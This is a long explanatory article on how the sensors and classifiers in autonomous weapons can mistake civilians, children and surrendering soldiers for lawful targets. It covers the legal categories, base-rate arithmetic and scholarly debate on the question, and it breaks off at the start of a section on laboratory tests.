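# How autonomous weapon sensors can mistake civilians, children and surrendering people for combatants

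## What the sensor measures and what the law asks

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Its sensors pick up heat, light, movement, shape, weight, sound or radio signals, and its software compares the readings with a target profile, a stored description of the kind of thing the weapon should attack. A profile might consist of the infrared signature and speed of one type of military vehicle. The weapon fires when the readings match the profile. This account comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict.

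Weapons of this kind have existed for decades and don't need artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles with no operator input during the engagement. Even a land mine fits the definition, with a pressure plate as its sensor and a weight as its target profile. A soldier and a farmer who step on the plate exert much the same force.

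Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually in places without civilians and with a supervisor who can call off an attack. People are harder to classify. A missile heading for a ship is a military target regardless of the circumstances, but a person's protection from attack depends on which side they belong to, what they are doing and whether they have given up fighting. A camera measures none of these directly, and whether software could infer them is disputed. False positives, in which the system labels a protected person as a target, matter most here. In a false negative, the system fails to detect a fighter or someone else it should have registered, such as a child standing beside a truck it is about to hit.

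Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of arms. In November 2026 its members gave themselves two years to draw up an international instrument but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

### Who picks the target

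The same image-recognition software can sit inside quite different arrangements, and its mistakes have different consequences in each.

The operator of an autonomous weapon system chooses a category of target and a place, such as armoured vehicles in a certain valley, and the weapon finds the individual vehicles. With other weapons, a person picks out and marks a particular vehicle, and the software keeps the aim on it. Outlook India reports, for example, that Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptor drones that carry out much of the interception themselves after an operator has selected the incoming drone and ordered the attack. The aim can still slip to a neighbouring object, but the software does not have to find a target itself. A decision-support system labels or recommends targets but applies no force, and a person decides whether to attack. Project Maven, a US Defense Department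 programme that detects and classifies objects in aerial video and satellite imagery, is an example.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) finds that NATO doctrine spreads the choice of a target over several stages. Political leaders decide which kinds of target to consider. Staff then develop candidates, check them against the law and rank them, and the crew must make a positive identification before firing. An autonomous weapon takes over only the last stage, matching a candidate against a profile that people wrote. Decision-support software can instead reduce the human's part to confirming its proposals.

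*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, provides that a weapon can still meet the definition of autonomous if a person set the parameters of its targets. In September 2026 the group's chair addressed the difficult case of a "specific group of targets". According to an automatic UN transcript, he said a weapon is autonomous if it determines what to engage within a class of targets, but not if the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a particular formation. He added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a later UN transcript.

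A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) summarises, found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise an operator. These figures give only a rough idea of proportions, because the count is nearly a decade old and its compilers did not claim it was complete.

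### One image, from lens to attack

In a somewhat simplified hypothetical case, a small armed drone patrols farmland near a village. Its target profile is "person carrying a rifle." A man walks into view with a hoe over his shoulder.

If the drone has a visible-light camera, the lens focuses reflected light onto a grid of cells, and each cell records numbers for red, green and blue. A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that surfaces give off and records one number per cell. It works at night, and a human body stands out well against cool ground, but the image lacks colour and most markings. A white cloth at air temperature may barely show, and a badge may not show at all.

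Either way, the drone's computer receives a block of numbers. The ICRC's 2019 report uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between these numbers and what a person understands from the same picture. An algorithm trained on photographs of cats on chairs may recognize cats only when they are on chairs, or may label a chair as a cat. A detector trained mostly on pictures of men holding rifles in open fields could make the same kind of mistake by relying partly on the field instead of the rifle.

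The detector is a program, now usually a neural network, that finds objects in the image. Its developers typically train it on many pictures in which people have boxed and labelled objects. For each object it finds, it outputs a location, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Here it puts a box round the man and outputs "person with rifle, 0.83".

A single frame is weak evidence, so a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame by position, speed and appearance, and the system can average the scores over a second or two. Averaging removes brief mistakes but not persistent ones. If the hoe looks like a rifle from this angle, it will still look like one for the next fifty frames. Trackers also sometimes swap identities when two people cross paths or one passes behind a wall, so a soldier's score can end up attached to a farmer.

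The designers set a confidence threshold of 0.80, so the man's score of 0.83 passes. A threshold of 0.90 would have excluded him, but it would also have excluded some real riflemen. The ICRC illustrates this trade-off with self-driving cars. Some have braked for hazards that were not there, and one, in a fatal accident in 2018, failed to identify a pedestrian and did not brake.

Finally, the system checks the tracked object against the target profile, which may contain further conditions, such as the object being inside a set area. If everything matches, the weapon aims and fires. According to the ICRC's position paper, the result depends on whether the profile describes a lawful target, whether the sensor picks up the right information, whether the software triggers correctly, and whether the strike lands where it should. Mistaking the man's hoe for a rifle is a software failure. If he were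 carrying a real rifle to guard his sheep, the sensor and software would work perfectly, but the profile would be at fault because owning a rifle does not make a person a lawful target.

### How much of a person fits in the picture

How well a detector can perform depends a good deal on how many pixels cover the person. If a camera 1,000 pixels wide views a strip 50 m across, each pixel covers 5 cm of the scene. A thermal sensor 640 pixels wide would have to narrow its view to 32 m for the same detail. At this resolution, an adult 1.75 m tall seen from the side is 35 pixels high, a 1.2 m child is 24 pixels high, and a 90 cm rifle is 18 pixels long and about one pixel wide.

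These illustrative figures are rather generous, since they leave out blur, vibration and video compression. Even so, a streak one pixel wide shows no magazine, stock or trigger guard, only a length and direction that a hoe handle, a crutch or a toy gun of similar size would also show.

Height in pixels can't reliably distinguish a child from an adult, even though a difference of eleven pixels is large. A child 1.2 m tall, roughly the height of a seven-year-old, is 24 pixels high, but so is an adult crouching to that height, or a standing adult far enough away that each pixel covers 7.3 cm. To tell them apart, the system must either measure range and estimate posture, or have enough detail to use bodily proportions. From directly overhead, only the outline of the head and shoulders is visible, so height can't be measured at all. Many fifteen-year-olds are as tall as adults, and height can't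 identify them as children at any resolution.

### The legal categories

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, classifies people by status and conduct. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states.

The enemy may attack combatants, who are the members of a party's armed forces other than medical personnel and chaplains. Everyone else is a civilian and is protected from attack except while taking a direct part in hostilities. Additional Protocol II has the same rule for internal conflicts, where lawyers tend to speak of fighters instead of combatants. Whether a civilian is participating directly can depend on facts that an image doesn't show. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell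 them for his own profit. If he is taking them to help the other side, he is participating directly and the enemy may attack him while he does it, even though the footage could be identical in both cases.

A combatant can also regain protection, and can do so within seconds. Under Article 41 a person is *hors de combat*, out of the fight, if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. He must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape. The article forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, to be *hors de combat*. States have not agreed on a signal for surrender. France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a request to talk.

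Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about whether they are one. The article gives no percentage for how much doubt is enough, and the ICRC holds that such judgements cannot be turned into numerical values in a target profile. The 0.80 in the drone example is therefore an engineering choice with no counterpart in the treaty. The presumption covers only civilian status, so a soldier who may be surrendering falls under the "should recognise" test of Article 41. The treaty also binds only states that have joined it, and Turkey reminded the experts in September 2026 that it has not.

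A child can be a combatant in law, because the Protocol's definition of a combatant, in Article 43, contains no minimum age. Article 77 separately obliges parties to refrain from recruiting children under fifteen and to take all feasible measures to keep them from taking a direct part in the fighting, and a treaty of 2000 raised the age for direct participation to eighteen. These duties fall on the recruiter. An armed force that enlists a fourteen-year-old breaks the law, but on the usual reading the child is then a member of the armed forces and the enemy may attack him. A civilian child who takes a direct part in hostilities also loses protection for that time. Most children in a war zone are civilians, so a detector that recognised children reliably would supply strong but not conclusive evidence of protected status. If it failed to detect a child, that would not be evidence that the person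 in view is a fighter.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Timing complicates this for the user of an autonomous weapon in a way it does not for a soldier with a rifle, because the user does not know at activation who will set the weapon off. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess beforehand every strike the weapon could make, over its whole area and period of operation. Sari disagrees about when the duty ends, arguing that nobody can fulfil it completely at activation because it applies to the actual person or object under attack. On either view, the duty is much easier to meet if the target's legal status does not change between activation and strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts tanks and warships, which are military by nature, with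 a bus that carries troops for a time but is carrying ordinary passengers again when the strike comes. People's legal status is even less stable, and the ICRC asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target them.

### When fighters are few

Even when the legal categories are settled and a detector performs well, most of its alarms can be false. For example, suppose a village has 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters who are lawful targets. A system that flags 95% of the fighters and 5% of everyone else would flag 19 fighters and 49 other people. Only 28% of the 68 people flagged would be lawful targets.

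The cause is the base rate, the share of the people in view who are in fact lawful targets. Call it *b*, call the share of fighters the system flags *s*, and call the share of others it flags *f*. Then

share of flags that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is small, the second term makes up most of the denominator unless *f* is also very small. The detection rate is 95% throughout the table, and the other values vary.

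| Fighters among 1,000 people | Others flagged | Correct flags | False positives | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 1% | 19 | about 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 19 | about 1 | 95% |
| 500 | 5% | 475 | 25 | 95% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% is a large improvement for any detector, but one flag in three would still fall on a protected person. For 95% of its flags to be correct in this village, the system could flag only about one in a thousand of the people who are not fighters. If 500 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the original detector would reach 95% without any improvement. A trial on a range full of soldiers can therefore measure the detector accurately and still greatly overstate how often its flags would be correct in the village.

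In the example, all 19 flagged fighters count as correct flags. If four of them were wounded or surrendering when the system flagged them, only 15 of the 68 flags (22%) would be correct, even though the detector's output would be the same.

### Where the errors come from

The percentages in the table are assumed, and in the field they vary for several reasons. Low resolution, as the pixel example showed, removes the detail that distinguishes a rifle from a hoe. Occlusion hides part of the scene, so a man behind a wall may be raising his hands without the sensor recording it. Smoke and dust scatter visible light and, when thick enough, weaken infrared as well. Heat clutter is a particular problem for thermal cameras because sun-warmed rocks, engines and animals all give off heat. On a hot afternoon, the ground can come so close to skin temperature that the outline of a body fades into it.

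Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the scenes it meets in use. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a short white paper (Colijn and Podar, 2025), mentions surroundings that change as a war drags on, new uniforms, and changes in legal definitions, but does not measure the problem. Developers often split one collection of images into training and test sets, so a high test score shows only that the detector works on images similar to those it was trained on.

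Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a detector is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 objects it scores at 0.9 are what the label says. A change in base rate alone can make the scores wrong. The detector in the last row of the table is right in 95% of its flags, so a score of 0.95 on each would be accurate. In the village, where one person in fifty is a fighter, only 28% of the same detector's flags are right, but the screen may still show 0.95. An operator who relied on that score, or a weapon with a threshold of 0.90, would be acting on a confidence level that was accurate in the first setting but is far too high in the village.

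People who annotate training images can label what a picture shows, such as a person, a rifle, a uniform or raised arms. They can seldom label someone a "combatant" or a "civilian taking a direct part in hostilities", because a picture rarely contains enough information to decide. A class such as "armed person" is therefore used in place of legal status, which wrongly includes a shepherd carrying a rifle and misses a fighter who has left his in a ditch. A test that counts rifles would record the shepherd as a correct detection. A sharper camera or more images with the same labels would not fix either error.

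## Arguments about whether a sensor can recognise a civilian or a surrender

### Children with toy guns

In 2012 Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, published *Losing Humanity*, an early call for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. In one of its scenarios, two children play with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. The report argues that a human soldier could recognise a game and a worried parent, while an autonomous weapon might register only two armed people and a third running towards it.

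A drone could kill this family if its software labels the toys as guns or treats the mother's run as an assault. A soldier might well mistake the toys for guns too, because a good replica looks real from a distance. He would then rely on other cues, such as the children's size, the way they move and what the mother is shouting. A drone whose target profile is "person carrying a rifle" doesn't use these cues, even if its camera and microphone record them.

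Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that a machine cannot accurately tell fighters from civilians. Fighters in present-day wars may not wear uniforms, so distinguishing them from civilians depends on recognising what they intend. According to the report, people can do this partly because they relate to one another as human beings, while a machine lacks emotions and the necessary knowledge of context and culture. The report raises the same concern about policing, where demonstrators may carry mock weapons or wear helmets and gas masks as part of their message. A person facing a machine might also not know how to behave, and the machine could register their fear as a threat.

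The premise about emotions is the weakest part of this argument. Software can learn from examples to label a frightened face or a playful movement without feeling anything, though only tests can show how reliably it does so. The premise about context is harder to answer, because the facts that make the scene harmless lie mostly outside the box that a detector draws round each child. Human Rights Watch calls it unlikely that a machine could ever interpret people in context as well as a person does, but it doesn't claim to have proved this. It mentions that companies already sell video software that they say identifies weapons.

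Better recognition would not protect every child, though. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells an episode from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). A young Afghan girl herding goats circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. She was probably taking a direct part in hostilities and would have lost her protection from attack while doing so, but the team chose not to shoot her. An autonomous weapon that classified her correctly might have shot her, so a more accurate classifier could have made her death more likely.

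### What a detected rifle proves

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, imagines a rule that classifies any human-sized heat source as an enemy soldier if it is within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm. A plastic toy might not produce that echo, so the rule could exclude children with toy guns, but it would still classify a shepherd carrying a rifle to guard his sheep as an enemy soldier.

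*Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by Maya Brehm for the British organisation Article 36, argues that detecting a firearm is not enough to make the person handling it a valid target, even when combined with data about clothes, gestures, height or location. Brehm argues that legal concepts such as membership of an armed group, direct participation in hostilities and *hors de combat* are fairly fluid, and that applying them requires a value judgement in the circumstances of the moment. A sensor records proxies for these concepts, and those proxies do not cover exactly the same people.

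The claim is plainly right about the rifle on its own, but harder to accept for the whole list. An infantryman who sees a man in enemy uniform firing from an enemy trench relies on clothes, gesture and location, and may lawfully shoot. If no combination of such features could ever suffice, human soldiers would often be unable to identify combatants either. The claim is much stronger for a civil war in which farmers own the same rifles as the fighters and nobody wears a uniform. There a person's status may depend on whose orders he follows or who his load of supplies is for, which an image can't show.

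Article 36 supports its argument with the example of "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men whose names the attacker does not know but whose behaviour or other characteristics it associates with terrorism. People take part in every such attack, so the strikes do not test autonomous weapons. Critics objected that the categories did not match the legal ones, that the evidence about each man was thin, and that civilian men "of military age" lost protection because of their age and sex. The last objection complicates attempts to protect children by their size. A target profile that excluded everyone small enough to be a child would help children, but nearly all the people still attacked by mistake would be adult civilians, who have the same right not to be attacked.

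One way to compensate for poor recognition is to clear people out of an area, control who enters and let the weapon treat anyone inside as a target. In the village of 1,000 people, this would raise the base rate, so a larger share of the weapon's flags would be right. Brehm objects that, although the attacker normally has to overcome the presumption of civilian status, people still inside the cleared zone would in practice have to show that they are not targets. A child who hid when the others left would have no way to show this to a drone.

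### Whose mistake it is

Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, an article in an online journal of law and security policy, argues that software has not made a mistake when it labels a child with a stick as an adult with a gun. Unless someone has hacked it or it has malfunctioned, a computer produces the output that its code and algorithms lead to, so the system has worked as designed. If people then kill the child on its recommendation, the fault is theirs. Armed forces accept that machines bear no responsibility under the laws of war. A machine can neither comply with those laws nor break them, whether its output is right or wrong, so a person who can answer for the decision has to catch the misidentification.

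To catch a sensor's mistake, the person checking its label must know what the software based the label on. For example, the training set may have had no pictures of children with sticks. The software may also treat digging beside a road at night as a sign of bomb-laying, although road crews in some countries work at night because it is cooler.

This argument is persuasive about blame, but it doesn't remove the error. Labelling a child with a stick "adult with a gun" is a mistake whoever is responsible, and engineers have to count such mistakes to find out how often they occur. "Worked as designed" is also ambiguous. The software executed its code correctly, but the people who ordered it wanted a detector that doesn't mistake sticks for guns.

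The example also depends on someone reading the label before anyone shoots, as a person does with the decision-support software it concerns. With an autonomous weapon, the duty to prevent the mistake falls on those who chose the training images, wrote the target profile and activated the weapon in a place where children play, and none of them ever sees this child's picture. Just Security concedes that even with decision support, it's possible that no one will be held responsible, because the operator may not have known about the system's biases, the designers may be indemnified against liability, and a court martial of the leaders who adopted the system is unlikely.

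### Being right by luck

A weapon can also identify a lawful target correctly by accident. Suppose the man with the hoe is a member of an armed group and a lawful target, but the drone flags him because his hoe looks like a rifle. A test that only compared labels with the truth would count this as a success, even though the drone would have flagged an innocent farmer in the same way.

Devitt applies philosophers' accounts of the difference between knowledge and a lucky guess to weapons. On the traditional account, a soldier knows that someone is a civilian if the person is one, the soldier believes it, and the belief is justified. In one of her examples, a soldier takes a man for a civilian because medics from Médecins Sans Frontières are helping him. The man is a civilian, but the organisation also helps fighters, so the soldier has poor evidence and is right by luck.

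Even good evidence may not be enough to know that civilians are present. Devitt describes a combatant in a tank who aims at a military building while watching a data feed that has always been reliable. The enemy has secretly replaced the feed with a false one that shows civilians in front of the building, and real civilians happen to be walking past at that moment. The combatant's belief that civilians are there is true and she has good grounds for it, but she would believe the same if the street were empty. Such examples are called Gettier cases, after the philosopher Edmund Gettier.

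Robert Nozick's remedy was a condition called tracking, which requires the belief to vary with the fact. If the person were not a civilian, the observer would not believe they were. The drone fails the equivalent condition in the hoe example. Reliabilism, another theory, requires the belief to come from a process that is usually right. It suits neural networks because testers can measure how often a network is right without being able to explain any single output. Ernest Sosa added that the success must come from skill, which rules out an archer whose arrow hits the bullseye because a gust of wind carried it there.

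Devitt proposes that a weapon might act on probabilities alone when it navigates, where mistakes do little harm, but should meet the stricter standard of knowledge, with human input, before it uses lethal force. A drone that normally combines its own visual classification with an operator's view and other intelligence might have to abandon its mission if it lost contact, even though its classifier still worked as well as before.

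The reliability of a process also depends on the setting. The Phalanx gun is reliable partly because hardly anything except a weapon meets its criteria, such as closing on the ship at a certain speed and still being able to manoeuvre to hit it. The person-detector in the village example was right far more often when half the people in view were fighters than when one in fifty was. On a reliabilist view, the same output from the same software could be justified in the first case but not in the second. The theories do not specify how reliable a process must be. Devitt expects people to demand far more reliability from a machine than from a soldier, since a single fault could recur in hundreds or thousands of copies.

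### What a surrender requires of a machine

Sparrow grants, for the sake of argument, that machines can often distinguish military from civilian objects. He asks what happens when a legitimate target surrenders. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not recognise a surrender, since people can, but he thinks this is much harder than recognising a legitimate target.

Part of the difficulty is perceptual. A system can find an enemy soldier by recognising what kind of thing is in front of it, but to recognise that he is surrendering, it must also register that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and put up his hands. Sparrow wrote in 2015 that robust, real-time object recognition from a moving platform in natural light was beyond the best computer vision of the day. That judgement is now out of date, but recognising a soldier is still a different task from recognising his actions.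 A detector that finds every soldier may still have no output for "has just put down his rifle".

The actions that signal surrender also differ with the setting. A tank crew typically surrenders by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle. A submarine crew surfaces, flies a white flag and comes on deck, or announces its surrender by underwater telephone. Ships use flags and lights. Sparrow thinks machines could plausibly learn signals like these, which are few and conventional. Infantry and irregular fighters in towns or jungle are the hardest case, because they may be half hidden and the two sides may not share conventions.

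Sparrow argues that because the signals vary, recognising a surrender ultimately means recognising an intention. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, to have the enemy notice this, and to make his signal so plain that failing to notice it would be negligent. If he sincerely means to stop, he surrenders by giving the signal, much as a person promises by saying "I promise", and from that moment he is no longer a lawful target.

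Some soldiers feign surrender in order to attack. This is perfidy, which the law forbids, and an army that has suffered it once will be slower to trust later surrenders. Troops could easily exploit a machine that accepted every raised hand by raising their hands whenever it approached and resuming fighting when it left. Sparrow adds that most autonomous weapons could not take prisoners. Soldiers who sincerely surrendered to a passing drone would be entitled to fight again if nobody came to collect them within a reasonable time. Their enemy might then regard every surrender to a machine as a trick.

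Perfidy, in this case faking a surrender, differs from the other difficulties because the two possible errors harm different people. If a drone accepts a false surrender, its side loses a target and perhaps the drone, or later some of its own troops. If it rejects a real one, it kills someone the law protects. Designers could reduce the second kind of error by making the drone accept doubtful surrenders, at some military disadvantage, but this would not enable it to recognise a signal that its sensors failed to resolve.

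### Ten seconds of warning

How much a weapon needs to recognise depends on how long it operates on its own. Sparrow says a weapon is on a "tight leash" if it is fast or short-range and chooses among a few targets that someone is watching at launch. The person who launches it can then check that nobody is surrendering. A weapon on a "long leash" may travel or wait for a long time, or have wide freedom to choose its targets.

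For example, an operator sees three armed soldiers in a trench and releases a small drone 200 m away. It flies at 20 m/s and arrives in ten seconds. Suppose its camera produces an image 1,000 pixels wide and, at any distance, captures a view as wide as that distance.

| Distance | Time left | Width covered by one pixel | Height of a standing adult | Thickness of a raised arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
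| 200 m | 10 s | 20 cm | 9 pixels | half a pixel |
| 100 m | 5 s | 10 cm | 18 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 50 m | 2.5 s | 5 cm | 35 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 20 m | 1 s | 2 cm | 88 pixels | 5 pixels |

If one of the soldiers drops his rifle and raises his hands after four seconds, the drone is 120 m away and his arms are less than a pixel thick in its image. They might become recognisable at about 50 m. If the software then averages its scores over one or two seconds, the drone has between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds left to turn away. A longer lens would give it more time, and smoke or the edge of the trench would give it less.

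Sparrow compares the tight leash to a torpedo. A heavy torpedo can run for up to forty minutes, during which the crew of the target ship could surrender. He thinks their deaths would be a tragedy but not a war crime, provided the ship was a lawful target at launch and had given no sign of surrender. By the same reasoning, the drone's operator would not be to blame for killing the man who raised his hands in the fourth second. The analogy weakens if the drone sends back video and accepts a command to turn away. An operator who watches the man surrender, has time to stop the drone and lets it continue is attacking someone he recognises to be *hors de combat*.

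The time between launch and attack matters, but so does whether a person chose the target. The torpedo runs for forty minutes, but it pursues a ship that a person chose. A drone sent over a ridge to attack whoever is in the next trench may need only ten seconds, but nobody has looked at the men there, and they may have had their hands up since before the launch.

Sparrow's example of a long leash is an unmanned submarine with orders to attack all military shipping in a wide area. It is more likely to meet a surrendered crew than a weapon on a short leash, but the chance does not rise in proportion to the time it operates, because the victors eventually take prisoners away. One could argue that the commander may accept this risk if it is small enough, given the area, the kinds of target and how well the weapon recognises surrender.

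Sparrow raises two objections to that argument. First, if an attacker owes precautions to the particular person in danger, a calculation about the average case does not meet that duty, because neither a human nor a competent machine has considered whether this person has surrendered. Second, the law forbids ordering that there be no survivors. A commander who sends a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may not want to deny anyone the chance to surrender, but he knows that some people will not get it. Whether he breaks the rule depends on whether it requires him to safeguard that chance or only forbids him to withhold it on purpose. Sparrow does not settle the question. He thinks such a use might be ethical if the risk were low enough, but he still has the intuition that it would be wrong to launch a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

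### Soldiers already in a machine's power

Surrender is only one way of becoming *hors de combat*. Article 41 also protects anyone who is "in the power of an adverse Party", which most readers take to mean prisoners. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood (2021) argue that the phrase covers many soldiers who are still armed and free.

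Umbrello and Wood start with a hypothetical encounter in the 1991 Gulf War. A brigade of American and allied tanks, far from any other troops or civilians, meets an Iraqi platoon on foot. The Iraqis have not surrendered, but their rifles cannot hurt a tank and they apparently have no radio to call for help. Umbrello and Wood suggest that the Iraqis are already *hors de combat* (out of combat), since nothing they do can affect the tanks, and that the crews may not simply kill them. If allied infantry were walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis would be even more outmatched, but they would be lawful targets because they could shoot the infantry. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says that a defenceless adversary is *hors de combat* even if he has not laid down his arms. Umbrello and Wood would replace "defenceless" with "powerless", because a soldier who cannot protect himself may still be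 able to do harm, and they think that ability should decide his status.

They then replace the tanks with an autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone. On its way to kill an insurgent leader, the drone passes over a company of heavily armed fighters in the hills. The fighters cannot harm it, so it should leave them alone. If the same drone is escorting a team of American commandos on the ground, it may attack the same fighters because they threaten the team, even though nothing about the fighters themselves has changed.

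Correctly identifying a man's uniform, rifle and posture would not settle whether a weapon may attack him, because that depends partly on who else he could harm and on what the weapon can withstand. A lightly built drone that a rifleman can shoot down might be allowed to attack people whom an armoured robot would have to spare. The answer can also change from day to day. During the battle for a city, armed enemies may still be able to harm civilians and so remain targets, but once an army holds the city, many more of them are in its power and therefore protected from attack. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single test for *hors de combat* status can be programmed into all autonomous weapons, and that commanders must be able to change the rules a weapon follows. The stronger side need not take the protected soldiers prisoner or feed them, and it may attack them if they refuse an order to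 throw down their rifles.

The paper's argument is about what the law requires, and it concedes that machines sensitive enough to comply are beyond present technology. It also accepts that people may reasonably disagree about the Iraqi platoon, and that its reasoning fails if the stronger side is at all unsure of its invulnerability. One objection is that armies may lawfully bomb a train full of troops far behind the front, who are just as powerless at that moment. The paper offers no direct answer, only the point that existing law is not fully coherent either, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in barracks.

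This depends on the ICRC's broad view of defencelessness, which one of the two, Wood (2026), has since called arguably incorrect in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He thinks nobody is truly defenceless until captured or incapacitated, because even an unarmed person can kill and can choose to go on fighting, however hopeless the odds. On this narrower view, the drone may lawfully attack the fighters in the hills.

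### Wood's reply to the critics

Most of Wood's article answers the objection that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot distinguish lawful targets from protected people. He argues that the law places the duty to distinguish on the people who attack, not on their equipment. A grenade cannot tell a soldier from a child, but it is still lawful because the soldier who throws it is responsible for where it lands. Wood would judge an autonomous weapon by whether a particular use of it, in a particular place, would be indiscriminate.

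This defeats the claim that autonomous weapons are unlawful as a class. Many attack only missiles or radars, which never requires a difficult judgement about a person. But critics can give up that claim and keep most of their position. Human Rights Watch asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that inherently lack meaningful human control, and for regulation of the rest. Wood's point about where the duty lies does not settle whether anyone could lawfully use weapons that seek out and attack people among civilians.

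He then argues that using an autonomous weapon can be lawful even when its mistakes are predictable. In his example, an enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians inside, including cleaners and secretaries. Its military value is high enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building and might harm people in the offices next door, or send in a small armed drone. The drone recognises combat dress very reliably and weapons less reliably. It will mistake some brooms and mops for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols, and its user expects it to shoot three to five civilians as a result.

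Wood argues that the drone is no less lawful than the bomb, even though it picks out the cleaner and shoots her, because only people can attack in the legal sense. The drone carries out a process, as a guided missile does, and its user has directed it at the command centre. The civilian deaths are expected but incidental in both cases, and the drone causes fewer of them. The law requires attackers to choose the means that minimises civilian harm, so the user must normally send the drone.

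The conclusion follows if the attack is the whole operation against the building. It is much less secure if every shot counts as an attack, or if, as Sparrow finds most natural, launching a weapon means attacking everything it might strike. Under either of these definitions, the user has attacked a cleaner when the only evidence of the cleaner's status was a broom, despite the presumption that people are civilians when their status is in doubt. The ICRC's view that a user must assess every possible strike beforehand is also hard to reconcile with treating the building as the only target. Wood acknowledges that his position is controversial, and notes that some scholars and the International Criminal Court would regard even the bomb as a breach.

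The example also relies heavily on comparing the drone with a bomb. Where bombing would be lawful, a drone that kills fewer civilians is an improvement. But nobody could plausibly justify bombing everyone in the village, so the comparison doesn't justify using a drone whose flags would mostly be wrong. Sending it would probably fail Wood's own tests of precaution and proportionality.

In wars where fighters look like civilians, Wood recommends that an autonomous weapon treat everyone as a civilian until they take part in the fighting. The system would have to establish whether a person is armed and whether they are using their weapon in a way that makes them a target, such as pointing it at friendly troops. Wood considers both to be tasks for object recognition, and thinks a system that followed this rule would be unlikely to attack protected people. The rule answers Article 36's objection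 about the shepherd, whose rifle is on his shoulder, but not the toy-gun scenario, because a child pointing a toy at a soldier would appear on camera to meet both conditions. Waiting for an actual shot would avoid this mistake, but Wood's rule does not require it.

Wood argues that the duty towards the wounded depends on what the attacker can reasonably know. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man scream and see that he is unarmed. The pilot of a fast jet cannot, and does not break the law by failing to notice. An autonomous weapon with poor sensors would likewise be lawful in some operations and not in others. Wood denies that technical limits excuse anyone, which could reward an army for buying worse cameras, because the limits restrict where a commander may use the weapon. He also accepts that a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would be illegal. An autonomous weapon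 must therefore have some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, or its user must limit it to tasks such as single strikes, in which it cannot return to kill the wounded.

Wood's answer on surrender is the most damaging to the critics, because many of them assume that a machine would have to read minds. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, and Wood infers that the soldier is responsible for making it clear. He can lay down his arms and raise his hands, show a white flag or call out. An aircraft can waggle its wings, although Sparrow found no widely agreed signal for aircraft. These acts usually leave people unable to fight as well as showing that they want to stop, so a machine can respond to the act without knowing the thought behind it. This takes away much of the force of Sparrow's argument from intention. It doesn't answer his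 point about perception, since the machine still has to detect the act in time, or his point about the long leash, since the user is not there to detect it instead. A signal that one army considers clear may also mean something else to another, as the disagreement between states over the white flag shows.

Wood goes further and says that machines can reliably recognise these patterns, and that some existing weapons already do. As evidence he cites two 2015 articles about South Korean sentry guns, but in his note he writes only that the guns "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender. Even if they can, that would reveal little about whether a drone could recognise surrender with two and a half seconds left and a man's arms two pixels thick in its image.

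## Laboratory tests on people, children, weapons and gestures

Wood treats spotting a weapon and recognising a surrender as object recognition tasks. Civilian researchers have tested software on parts of both tasks, usually for other purposes, such as detecting pedestrians for driverless cars, finding guns in security camera footage, or controlling a drone by waving at it. None of these systems was a weapon, and nearly everyone in the images was either going about their business in a street or acting for the camera, so the error rates do not transfer to a battlefield. The tests can still show which people and objects this kind of software gets wrong, and how far its results depend on the pictures.

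### Children in the road

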